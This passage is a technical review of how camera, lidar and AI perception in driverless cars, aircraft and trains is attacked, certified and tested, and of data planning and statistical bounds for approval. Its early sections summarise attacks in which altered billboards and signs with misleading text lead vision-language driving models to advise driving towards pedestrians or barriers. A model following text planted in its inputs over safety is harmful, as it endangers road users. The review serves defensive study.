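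Sato and colleagues consider fusion helpful but far from sufficient, because driverless cars rely heavily on lidar. They recommend stronger randomisation and coding of the lidar pulses. They also suggest that cars check the point cloud for the distinctive noise such an attack leaves, and slow down when they detect it. Slowing down would limit the harm but would also let an attacker disrupt traffic.

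### Posters and words that mislead vision-language models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, used the CARLA simulator to test three vision-language models that recommend what a car should do. The researchers could send images to the models and read the answers, but had no access to the models' internal workings. In one scene, they altered an advertisement on a bus shelter to try to make the model drive on towards a pedestrian at a crossing. In the other, they used a motorway billboard to try to make it steer towards a barrier.

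| Model | Unsafe advice, no attack | Unsafe advice, attack | Pedestrian mentioned, no attack | Pedestrian mentioned, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The figures are shares of video frames. The unsafe-advice figures cover both scenes, while the pedestrian figures cover only the crossing. At the crossing, LeapVAD gave unsafe advice in 68.4% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. These shares add up to 116.6%, so in at least 16.6% of frames it mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended the unsafe action. A test of detection alone would have counted those frames as successes.

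This attack also depended on distance. It worked best between 10 and 25 m and mostly failed within 5 m and beyond 30 m, where the picture looked too small. At the 30 km/h used in the crossing scene, a car needs about 5 m to brake even if it reacts at once, so correct advice at 5 m would come too late. The unsafe advice typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, or three to four seconds, so a filter that waits for several frames to agree would not have removed it. Fernandez and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation and leave physical trials to later work.

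An attacker may need only written words, rather than a misleading pattern, if the model treats text in the scene as instructions. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues added signs with misleading text to photographs of real streets. Their attacks on driving decisions had a success rate of 81.8%, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). They used the general-purpose models GPT-4o and InternVL. They also used printed signs to misdirect a small robot car in a university corridor. The Decoder reports that the text could override safety concerns even when the model recognised pedestrians in the way.

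Ignoring all text would block this attack, but a car has to read road signs and sometimes a handwritten notice about a closed street. *CHAI* therefore argues that the model should check whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task, which is much harder to test than recall. The results are a warning for developers who plan to let such models choose manoeuvres, but they don't measure the risk in current production cars, which may use different models and verify their decisions with other software.

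### What a robustness certificate covers

Developers can make attacks harder by training on altered images. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four ordinary networks correctly classified an altered speed limit sign in 6 of 16 photographs, and the same networks with a new defence did so in 12. The photographs were all taken within 4.6 m of one sign, and the researchers did not test attacks adapted to the defence.

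A certified defence aims to end this contest with a mathematical proof that no change in a set S can alter the model's answer. One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added to each and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, it cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than:

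certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.64. In a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, this allows every pixel value to change by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. It does not allow a single pixel to change from black to white, which is a total change of 1.73. A sticker that covers 5% of the image and changes each pixel value there by 0.5 produces a total change of 12.4, about 19 times the radius.

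Other certificates are designed for stickers. The classifier labels many narrow strips of the image separately, and each label counts as one vote. If strips 4 pixels wide start at each of 64 columns, a sticker 8 pixels wide can touch at most 11 of them. It can switch at most 11 votes from the leading answer to another, so an answer that leads by more than 22 votes cannot change, whatever the sticker shows. This guarantee covers one sticker up to a stated size. In a full camera frame, a sticker 8 pixels wide at 40 m is 32 pixels wide at 10 m, so the guarantee may no longer hold as the car approaches.

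Physical changes often fall outside the sets of changes that certificates cover. Turning a sign slightly or casting a shadow across it changes thousands of pixels at once, and false lidar echoes do not change the camera image at all. Researchers have certified some systems that combine sensors, as Zhang and colleagues note, but each proof covers only the changes it defines. A certificate also applies to one input at a time and guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong. Bounds based on total variation, which measures how far a whole distribution has moved, limit the average loss, so they do not guarantee a correct answer for any particular input either.

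### Traffic cones in Denver

The best-documented recent interference with robotaxis uses much cruder methods than any of these experiments. In Denver, a man has repeatedly stopped Waymo cars, placed traffic cones around them and thrown eggs at them. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cars stay put because they treat cones as marking areas they must not enter. Police link the man to about 30 incidents since September, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000.

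The cars detected the cones correctly, but the software wrongly treated them as a sign that someone with authority had closed the road, so a more robust detector would not help. For a person who only wants to stop a robotaxi, a cone is cheaper and more reliable than a laser or a specially designed poster. Similarly, anyone who wants to hide a stop sign can remove it.

However, drivers notice a missing sign and report it. A sign with a few stickers looks normal to them and could stay up for weeks while every car with the same software misreads it. The shortage of known cases is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an operator may record a successful attack as an ordinary misreading. In current results, published sticker attacks are unreliable against production cars, although C2's stop-sign reader is a serious exception. Lidar attacks are more reliable but require expensive equipment.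 The most important open question is how they affect a car that also uses cameras and radar.

### Aircraft and trains

Pilots in the United States reported more than 12,000 laser strikes on aircraft in 2024, and a landing camera would be exposed to the same beams. False satellite signals have also given airliners wrong positions near conflict zones. A visual landing system could independently check satellite positioning, but only if it doesn't rely on the same false position to choose a runway from its database.

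*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists attacks as one of three main challenges for runway detectors. The consistency check described earlier offers some protection, because to pass it, a false runway would need four corners that fit the stored dimensions from every position on the approach. The check would not help if an attack hid the real runway, but the pilot or autopilot could then abandon the landing.

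On railways, small alterations are hard for a camera to resolve at long distances. If a lens makes a person 10 pixels wide at 690 m, a 20 cm sticker at that distance is only 4 pixels wide, too small to show a detailed pattern. In yards, train cameras view signs from much closer. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a separate program that checks each sign the network recognises during yard movements. The program is meant to catch false or misread signs, but it does not detect signs the network has missed, so hiding a sign would bypass it.

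## How data are planned and tested before approval

A developer can prepare for many of the changes described so far by recording them before approval, for example by driving in snow or filming through a scratched cover. No data set can include everything, so the developer has to choose which conditions to record, and keep some of the recordings for the test. The process has seven steps:

1. List the parameters that describe the operating conditions, such as light and rainfall.
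2. Set a range for each parameter.
3. Write requirements for the data, such as how accurate the labels must be.
4. Collect and label recordings.
5. Check which conditions the recordings cover.
6. Divide the recordings into separate sets for training and testing.
7. Test the trained model on recordings it was not trained on.

### Rules and standards in 2026

EASA's *Concept Paper* of March 2024 describes all seven steps for aviation, but only as guidance. On 10 November 2025, the agency published its first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general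 specifications to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA also released a third issue of the *Concept Paper* for a ten-week comment period. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for them to ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant will detect drift in the data after the system enters service.

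Aviation already has standards for software (DO-178) and for aeronautical data (DO-200B). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that they are insufficient because machine learning is driven by data rather than by written requirements, as conventional development is. In March 2024, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still writing a joint standard to fill this gap, ARP6983/ED-324, and EASA said it would refine its own guidance as that work progressed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out the terms that the standard is to use for an operational design domain (ODD), and proposes that developers analyse unexpected data from service and update the ODD.

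ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for road vehicles, covers the whole life of a data set and has a separate chapter on measures during operation. For railways, the second phase of EN 50126 requires a definition of the system's operational context, but no railway standard appears to specify in similar detail how to choose and check training data. The safe.trAIn project therefore had to construct its own safety argument.

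### Parameters and their ranges

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an ODD into three groups. Environmental parameters cover conditions outside the vehicle, such as rain, dust and brightness. Operational parameters cover the vehicle's own behaviour, such as its speed, height and pitch. System health parameters cover whether the system has to work only in good condition or also with ageing parts and failed sensors. A developer who omits the third group may collect data only through clean, new lenses.

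The learned component usually has a narrower range of operating conditions than the whole system. For example, a train may run in any fog, while its obstacle detector is meant to work only when visibility exceeds a stated limit. In exceptional cases, EASA accepts a wider range for the component than for the system if the extra training data improve the component's performance.

The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. A train needs about 77 m to stop from 40 km/h and 690 m from 120 km/h, so the minimum visibility has to rise with speed. A list that separately allows "speeds up to 120 km/h" and "visibility above 100 m" would permit a train to travel at 120 km/h even when visibility is shorter than its stopping distance.

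EASA expects specialists to review the parameters in an ODD, their ranges and the links between them. But it gives developers no format or method for writing an ODD, according to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025). Two companies could therefore list quite different parameters for the same landing camera.

### Data inside, at the edge of and outside the ODD

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their categories with a model used during take-off. Its ODD has only two parameters, altitude from sea level to 15,000 ft and airspeed from Mach 0 to 0.4. The altitude range excludes airports below sea level because there were too few take-off data from them to train the model.

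| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there is no runway |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.5 at 5,000 ft |
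| Inlier | Outside the ODD, but a data error places it inside | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the list lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Some outliers come from normal operation. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so an operator that starts flying them would find the range too narrow. The developer would then have to extend the range, collect more data and test again.

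Novelty data are the most troublesome for a frozen model. For example, the developer of an infrared landing camera might list weather, time of day and runway width, but not the type of approach light. If an airport then changes to LEDs, every listed parameter is still within its range, but the lights barely show in the camera's image. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in service may not detect such data, because any parameter the monitor could measure would already be on the list.

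That is a little too pessimistic for images. EASA describes a statistical check that estimates whether a set of images comes from the same distribution as the development data, without anyone having to specify what has changed. Such a check might well detect the missing lights, but it could not detect a new speed limit on an unsigned street.

### What the data have to satisfy

Before collecting any data, the developer writes down the requirements for each kind. EASA's list includes accuracy, resolution, label quality, traceable origin and protection against corruption. EASA also warns of errors that arise when the cameras used in development differ from those used in service, or when all the data come from a single source.

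The item most relevant to foreseeable change is timeliness, the level of confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. The developer of a landing system that will enter service in 2027 and fly for 20 years would need images of both kinds of approach light, because the FAA will be replacing incandescent lamps with LEDs during that period. EASA proposes ways to check completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence, but none for timeliness. The developer has to find out which changes are coming, and an authority has little basis for judging whether the search was thorough.

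Completeness means that the data include all relevant conditions, and representativeness means that conditions occur in the data as often as in service. These two aims can conflict. If dense fog makes up 0.1% of driving, a representative set of 10,000 recordings contains about ten with dense fog, too few to measure a miss rate. The developer can collect extra fog recordings and weight the result by exposure, using the formula from the first section. The weights have to come from trip logs or weather records, since the enlarged data set no longer reflects how common fog is.

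A data set can also look representative on each parameter and still lack an important combination. Suppose 30% of driving is at night and 20% is in rain, and the two are unrelated, so 6% is on rainy nights. A data set with 30% night driving and 20% rain would pass a separate check of each parameter even if it included no rainy nights.

### 65,536 combinations

EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into levels and counting the recordings for each combination of levels to find any that are missing. Suppose a road-vehicle developer uses eight parameters: light, rainfall, visibility, road surface, lens condition, sensor alignment, distance and type of object. With four levels each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations.

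Even a large set of random recordings leaves many cells empty. If all cells were equally likely, the expected share of empty cells would be:

share of empty cells ≈ e^(−recordings / cells)

With 10,000 recordings, about 86% of the cells would be empty, and with 65,536 recordings, 37% still would be. In practice some conditions are much rarer than others, so even more cells would be empty.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the parameters. With two levels per parameter, there are only 256 cells, and 10,000 equally spread recordings would almost certainly fill them all. The data would be the same, but each cell would cover more varied conditions.

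Pairwise coverage is a common way to reduce the number of tests. It requires every level of each parameter to occur with every level of each other parameter. Eight parameters with four levels each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which gives 448 combinations to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, one per pair, and 32 well-chosen tests can cover all 448.

| Parameters considered together | Possible combinations | Share that 32 tests can cover |
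|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 100% |
| 2 | 448 | 100% |
| 3 | 3,584 | At most 50% |
| 4 | 17,920 | At most 12.5% |
| All 8 | 65,536 | 0.05% |

Pairwise coverage finds failures that depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss those that depend on three. For example, a low sun reflected from a wet road and scattered by a scratched lens might hide a cyclist. The 32 tests would include each pair of these conditions, but perhaps never all three together. Covering every combination of three parameters would take at least 64 tests. Each test also needs several independent recordings, because a detector may find one cyclist and miss another under the same conditions.

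Shahbeigi and colleagues propose situation coverage, which applies this kind of grid to camera faults. They list 22 factors in five groups, from manufacturing differences to scratches and power supply problems, and give each factor two or three states. Experts note which faults occur together, so the developer can drop impossible combinations. The five grids contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Each situation becomes part of a requirement, for example that the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away in that situation.

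The five grids add up to 252 situations, but no single grid combines a scratched lens with poor light, because the two belong to different groups. Combining all five grids would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 80.6 million situations. Removing impossible combinations helps little, since it shrinks only one grid, from 144 situations to 108. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to later work and report no experiments. A yes-or-no state is also too crude for deliberate attacks, whose effect depends on which attack the attacker chooses.

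EASA also describes using software to reduce each image to two or three numbers, then plotting the images as points and looking for gaps, which can reveal where the data are thin. But a condition that nobody recorded may leave no gap, because the software derives the axes from the recordings. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several such methods for EASA on tasks that included inspecting aircraft for damage. They found that no single method was sufficient and that all the results needed rigorous expert analysis.

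### How held-back data determine what a test shows

EASA asks for three separate data sets. Developers use the training set to fit the model and the validation set to compare versions during development. They keep the test set for the final check. For safety-related systems, no data point in the test set may also appear in either of the other two.

Keeping test frames out of the training set is not enough for video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a developer randomly puts 80% of the frames from a drive into the training set, about 96% of the remaining frames have at least one immediate neighbour in it. The test then mostly measures how well the model handles scenes it was trained on. To measure how well it handles new scenes, the developer has to hold back whole groups of recordings.

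| Recordings held back | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Random frames | Performance on almost the same scenes as in training |
| Whole drives | Performance on the same roads on another day |
| A city, airport or railway line | Performance at a new site |
| A camera model | Performance after a camera replacement |
| The latest year | Performance after a year of ordinary change |

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* that the choice can change the result a great deal, though they worked with a different kind of sensor. They used smartphone magnetometers in a disused silver mine, where ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place. A neural network learned to recognise 95 classes, mostly short stretches of tunnel combined with a walking direction. The score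 was macro-averaged precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Precision for a class is the share of the network's predictions of that class that were right, and the macro-average is the mean over all classes, so each counts equally.

The researchers trained 112 versions of the network with each of three methods of holding back test data. The median score was 0.99 when the test data were chosen at random, 0.80 when they came from a phone absent from training, and 0.53 when both the phone and the person carrying it were absent. When the researchers compared scores version by version, the random split overstated the score by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person with a new phone.

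Much of the problem came from overlap between samples. Each sample was a window of up to 700 successive readings. With the smallest step, each window began one reading after the previous one, so consecutive 700-reading windows shared 99.86% of their data. Increasing the step from 2 to 100 readings lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.26, although part of that drop came from having fewer training samples.

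A developer who relied on the random split would also have chosen the worse design for service. Adding the phone's orientation to one type of input raised the score by a median of 0.17 with a random split but lowered it by 0.09 on an unseen phone.

Platte and colleagues returned after 34 months with a new phone model and tested the unchanged networks. The networks had already been tested on an unseen person and phone, with a median score of 0.66 for the best type of input. That score fell to 0.42 on the 42 classes the researchers could still reach. Part of the drop may come from the location markers, which they had to reconstruct. The sizes of these drops don't apply to cameras, but overlapping samples and repeated use of the same devices are just as common in driving data.

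Holding back one group of data at a time has limits. Testing a new camera in familiar cities and the old camera in a new city does not show what happens with a new camera in a new city. A company with only two camera models can test only the change from one to the other, in either direction. Holding back a year of recordings measures only that year's changes, which may have been small.

Recordings held back for testing cannot also be used for training. One compromise is to train the model several times, leaving out a different city each time, and then train the final version on all the cities. Testing each earlier model on the city omitted from its training indicates how well this kind of model performs in a new city, but those models differ slightly from the one that enters service. The final version still needs its own untouched test set.

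A test set also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to compare models. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, warn that developers must carefully control how many models they evaluate on it. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on the same 1,000 objects, and each model has a true recall of 95%. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 96.3% by luck. Models usually make some of the same errors on the same images, so the real gain is smaller, but the chosen model's score is still inflated.

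### Adding faults to test data

A developer can fill some gaps in the data by adding faults to existing recordings, for instance with the fault toolkit of Possenti and colleagues. The scene and labels stay the same, so any change in the detector's output comes from the added fault. EASA says that disturbances in stability tests should match the ODD, so the developer needs measurements of how severe the real fault becomes.

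The order in which a simulation applies darkness, blur and noise also matters. Reducing the light to a hundredth should cut the signal-to-noise ratio to a tenth. But dividing a daytime image by 100 reduces the noise along with the signal and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the simulated night image has far too little noise for its brightness. Blurring a recorded image causes a similar error, because it smooths the sensor's noise as well as the scene, whereas an out-of-focus lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise.

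A developer can correct both errors by starting from raw readings and adding realistic noise. But raw readings still lack detail where bright sky saturated the sensor, and a fault library omits any fault that nobody thought to include.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Track tests avoid these errors because they use real sensors in real light. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, added "robustness layers" to its crash avoidance tests in 2026. Its standard tests use closely controlled speeds and positions. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform in each test, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection. The new layers add variations that affect perception, such as darkness, glare, rain, dirt and roadside clutter, or control, such as small changes in the other car's speed or direction.

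Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured the effect of the robustness layers that a test track can reproduce. They fitted a saloon car with one production camera and one long-range radar, drove it towards a target car, and compared the detections with satellite positions accurate to 2 cm. Darkness clearly reduced how often the camera detected the target and made its distance and speed estimates less accurate. Changing the target's heading reduced camera detections between 100 and 150 m. The radar was hardly affected. In the crossing tests, neither sensor detected the target early enough for a useful comparison.

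Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying better sensors. The study left out rain, fog, dirt and changes in the target's appearance, which weakens this conclusion. Manufacturers demonstrate most perception layers with data from public roads, and Perez and colleagues themselves expect those layers to have a significant effect.

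Appearance is difficult to test on a track because the pedestrians and cars there are dummies. If a camera fails to recognise a dummy in an unusual coat, the coat may be the cause, or the altered dummy may no longer look like a person. The layers are also part of a consumer rating, so a car can be approved without doing well in them. But ratings influence sales, which gives manufacturers a reason to collect data on darkness and bad weather that approval rules may not require.

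### Where synthetic images help

A simulator can place a child on a motorway or an aircraft on a dangerously steep approach, with exact labels. It can render the same scene in eight kinds of weather, which no test track can do. EASA says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for models trained to imitate an accurate simulation, where the simulation provides the correct outputs.

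The main doubt about simulated camera images is whether a detector responds to them as it would to real ones, since even a change of simulator lowered a detector's performance in the LARD tests. A developer can check a simulator by recreating real drives and comparing the detector's misses object by object. Equal miss rates alone are weak evidence, because the detector might miss distant pedestrians in the real images and nearby ones in the simulated images. Even a close match on dry roads is little evidence of a match in snow, so the developer needs at least some real recordings of snow for comparison.

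## What statistics can say about conditions not yet seen

However well a developer plans the data, some conditions will be missing from it or rarer than in service. Statistical methods can use the test results to estimate the error rate in service or set an upper limit on it. Each method assumes that service resembles the test in some particular way, and if that assumption is wrong, the calculation still produces a plausible number.

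### Reweighting the test results

Importance weighting applies the exposure formula from the first section to individual test examples:

weight of x = P_field(x) / P_test(x)

estimated field error = average over the test examples of (weight × loss)

The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In the first section's example, the mix changed from 80% clear days, 10% rain and 10% night to 50%, 20% and 30%. The weights are therefore 0.625, 2 and 3, and they raise the estimated miss rate from 1.8% to the correct 3.1%. This weighting works for covariate shift. Under label shift, the weight depends only on how often each class occurs, according to *Learning under Target Shift* (2026).

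Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few examples count for more than the rest:

equivalent sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With the weights above, 1,000 test pedestrians give an estimate about as precise as 620 drawn from the new mix would. Larger weights reduce precision further. If a test set of 10,000 objects includes ten in dense fog, and fog makes up 5% of service, each of those ten has a weight of 50. Missing one more of them adds half a percentage point to the estimated miss rate. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single data point can dominate such a calculation.

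The method also requires every condition in service to have occurred in the test. If nobody recorded snow, P_test is zero for snow and the weight is undefined. Adding sunny images cannot make up for the missing snow images.

The weights depend on a forecast of exposure, which is uncertain before launch. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore uses a range of probabilities for each condition in service. In the example, if rain stays at 20% and the share of night driving is between 20 and 40%, the miss rate is between 2.6 and 3.6%.

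If nobody has sorted the images by condition, software has to estimate the weights by comparing test images with images from service. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses the difficult case where the weights have no upper limit. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that finds where two sets of driving data differ and reweights only there. The method reduced an estimate's error by 71.2% on synthetic data, but it locates differences only when the shift is moderate.

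In principle, collecting extra recordings of difficult conditions and weighting the results, as described earlier, would also reduce the distance a test fleet has to cover. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) found no published work that calculates how much less road testing would be needed.

### Counting sites instead of images

Weighting cannot help with an airport that nobody has visited, but a random sample of airports provides evidence about the others. Suppose a landing system passes its test at all n airports in the sample. The largest share q of failing airports that is still compatible with this result, at confidence 1 − α, satisfies:

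(1 − q)ⁿ = α

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses this formula for nuclear reactor protection systems. The table gives q at 95% confidence (α = 0.05).

| Sites tested without a failure | Upper bound on the share of failing sites |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

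A system that passed at eight randomly chosen airports, the number Chigot and colleagues used for testing, could still fail at almost a third of all airports.

Thousands of images from one airport are not independent tests, because they share the features that might cause a failure, such as a narrow runway or a river beside it. Bishop and Povyakalo quote the safety standard IEC 61508, which requires test runs to be independent "with respect to the cause of a failure". Treating 30,000 images from 30 airports as independent tests would give a bound of 0.01% instead of 9.5%, but the lower figure would apply only to further images from the same 30 airports.

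Extra images do make the estimated average miss rate more precise, but only up to a point. For m sites with k images each:

equivalent number of independent images = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how alike the results from one site are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, then 1,000 images from each of 30 airports provide as much information as 149 independent images. With 10,000 images from each airport, the equivalent number is 150.

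*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's published total of 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, which came from four metropolitan areas. Those miles are strong evidence about the four areas, but they count as a sample of only four when used to predict results in an unfamiliar city, and Waymo did not choose the four at random.

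Random choice is the hardest requirement to meet. The LARD researchers chose busy airports with good satellite images, so a bound based on their list would not cover a grass strip. A test in July also provides no evidence about the same runway under snow. For a railway with 20 lines, the simplest answer is to test all of them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) offers more cautious bounds for assessors who doubt that their tests were independent.

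A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If it fails at 0.5% of airports, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 airports without a failure. One failure raises the number of airports needed to 473. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate such chances in advance. In one of their examples, the true error rate is 5% and the limit is 10%. Showing that the rate is below the limit for one group, with an 80% chance of success, takes 179 examples. Showing it for 50 groups at once takes 450 examples for each. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407. A separate guarantee for every kind of weather or runway therefore takes a great deal of data, especially if the system is only slightly better than the regulator requires.

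A bound from failure-free tests also weakens when the mix of operating conditions changes. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes and no failures, which limits the failure rate to 0.1% at 95% confidence. Only six of those tests belong to the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of service, the bound rises to 4.0%, even without a failure. Adding 300 tests of the rare class beforehand would have kept the bound at about 0.2%. A developer who expects more night flights or more snow can therefore keep the bound low with relatively few extra tests, provided the condition is one of the classes they have identified.

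### Estimating what testing has not yet encountered

A different calculation estimates how often a vehicle will meet a type of condition that never occurred in testing. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011). Their estimate needs only two counts:

chance that the next trip brings an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

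The chance that the next trip will be of a type not yet seen is about f₁/n, where n is the number of trips and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. If 40 types each occurred once in 10,000 trips, the chance is about 0.4%. This is because a trip picked at random from the 10,000 is of a type not seen in the other 9,999 only if that type occurred once, which is true of 40 trips.

A chance of 0.4% is not negligible for a fleet. At 10,000 trips a day, about 40 trips on the first day would involve a type absent from testing. Many would be harmless, since an unfamiliar condition need not cause an error. The estimate is also uncertain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states a general limit on how far the true unseen share can exceed its expected value:

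chance of an excess of ε or more ≤ e^(−ε²n)

For 10,000 trips and 95% confidence, ε is 1.7 percentage points, more than four times the estimate itself.

As with coverage grids, the result depends on how finely engineers divide conditions into types. In 10,000 trips, "rain" will occur many times, but "heavy rain at dusk on a concrete road behind a lorry" might occur just once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities into 44 and then 78 types, by adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement, raised the share of data in thinly covered types. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples. An estimate of 0.4% is therefore hard to interpret without the list of types used to calculate it.

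More testing reduces the chance of meeting an unseen condition, but sometimes very slowly. Suppose 1% of trips involve one of 10,000 rare types of event, each with a one-in-a-million chance per trip. After 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip involves an unseen type is 0.99%. After 100,000 trips it is 0.90%, and after a million it is 0.37%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a long tail of rare events could make it too expensive to find enough unknown hazards before deployment. Yet a safety standard quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable.

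The estimate fails when the world changes, because it is valid only if the next trip comes from the same distribution as the test trips. Before electric scooters reached a city, no test vehicle could have encountered one there, so scooters contributed nothing to f₁. An estimate of 0.4% could have been correct until a rental company put 5,000 scooters on the streets.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to types of failure and to developers who check the results as they go. Such checking is risky with an ordinary confidence bound, because a developer who stops at the first good result will sometimes stop on a lucky one. The paper's bound stays valid at every check. In a trial on AI coding agents, it held throughout 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of runs, against a target of 95%.

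Their proof relies on a fixed world, where the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues. If that chance could change arbitrarily between tests, they write, the problem would be "hopeless", because past tests would provide no information about future ones. The tasks in testing may differ from those in service, but only by a known and limited ratio, which amounts to importance weighting again. Li and colleagues also point out that if the harm from an event has no upper limit and the event is too rare to appear in the sample, no sampling method can bound its expected harm.

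### Bounds on the error after a shift

Some theorems limit the error in service without requiring an error rate for each condition. They use a measure of how far the distribution has moved. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. For a list of conditions, it is half the sum of the changes:

total variation = ½ × sum over the conditions of |test share − field share|

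field error ≤ test error + total variation

In the example, the shares change by 30, 10 and 20 points, so the total variation is half their sum, or 30 points. The test miss rate was 1.8%, so the bound is 31.8%, about ten times the true value of 3.1%. The bound is so loose because it allows for the detector missing every pedestrian in the additional rain and darkness, when it actually misses 4 to 6% of them. It also holds only if images within each condition look the same as in the test. Otherwise, the total variation can exceed 30 points.

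The bound is much tighter for a completely new condition. If 5% of driving moves into snow, the total variation from the previous mix is 5 points, and the bound is 3.1% + 5% = 8.1%. The first section's direct calculation gave a maximum of 7.9%, so the bound can hardly be improved when the error rate in snow is unknown.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start from a similar theorem. They define their divergence as twice the total variation, so their version gives an even looser 61.8% here, and they add a term for changes in the right answers. They consider this first bound of limited use, because nobody can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their main theorem, for models that give yes-or-no answers, replaces it with a divergence that depends on the type of model:

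field error of h ≤ test error of h + ½ × d + λ

- h is the trained model, and H is the set of models from which training selects it, such as one network with every possible setting of its weights.
- d, written d_HΔH in the paper, compares pairs of models from H. For each pair, one measures how often the two models disagree on test inputs and on field inputs. d is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair.
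- λ is the smallest sum of test error and field error that any single model in H can achieve.

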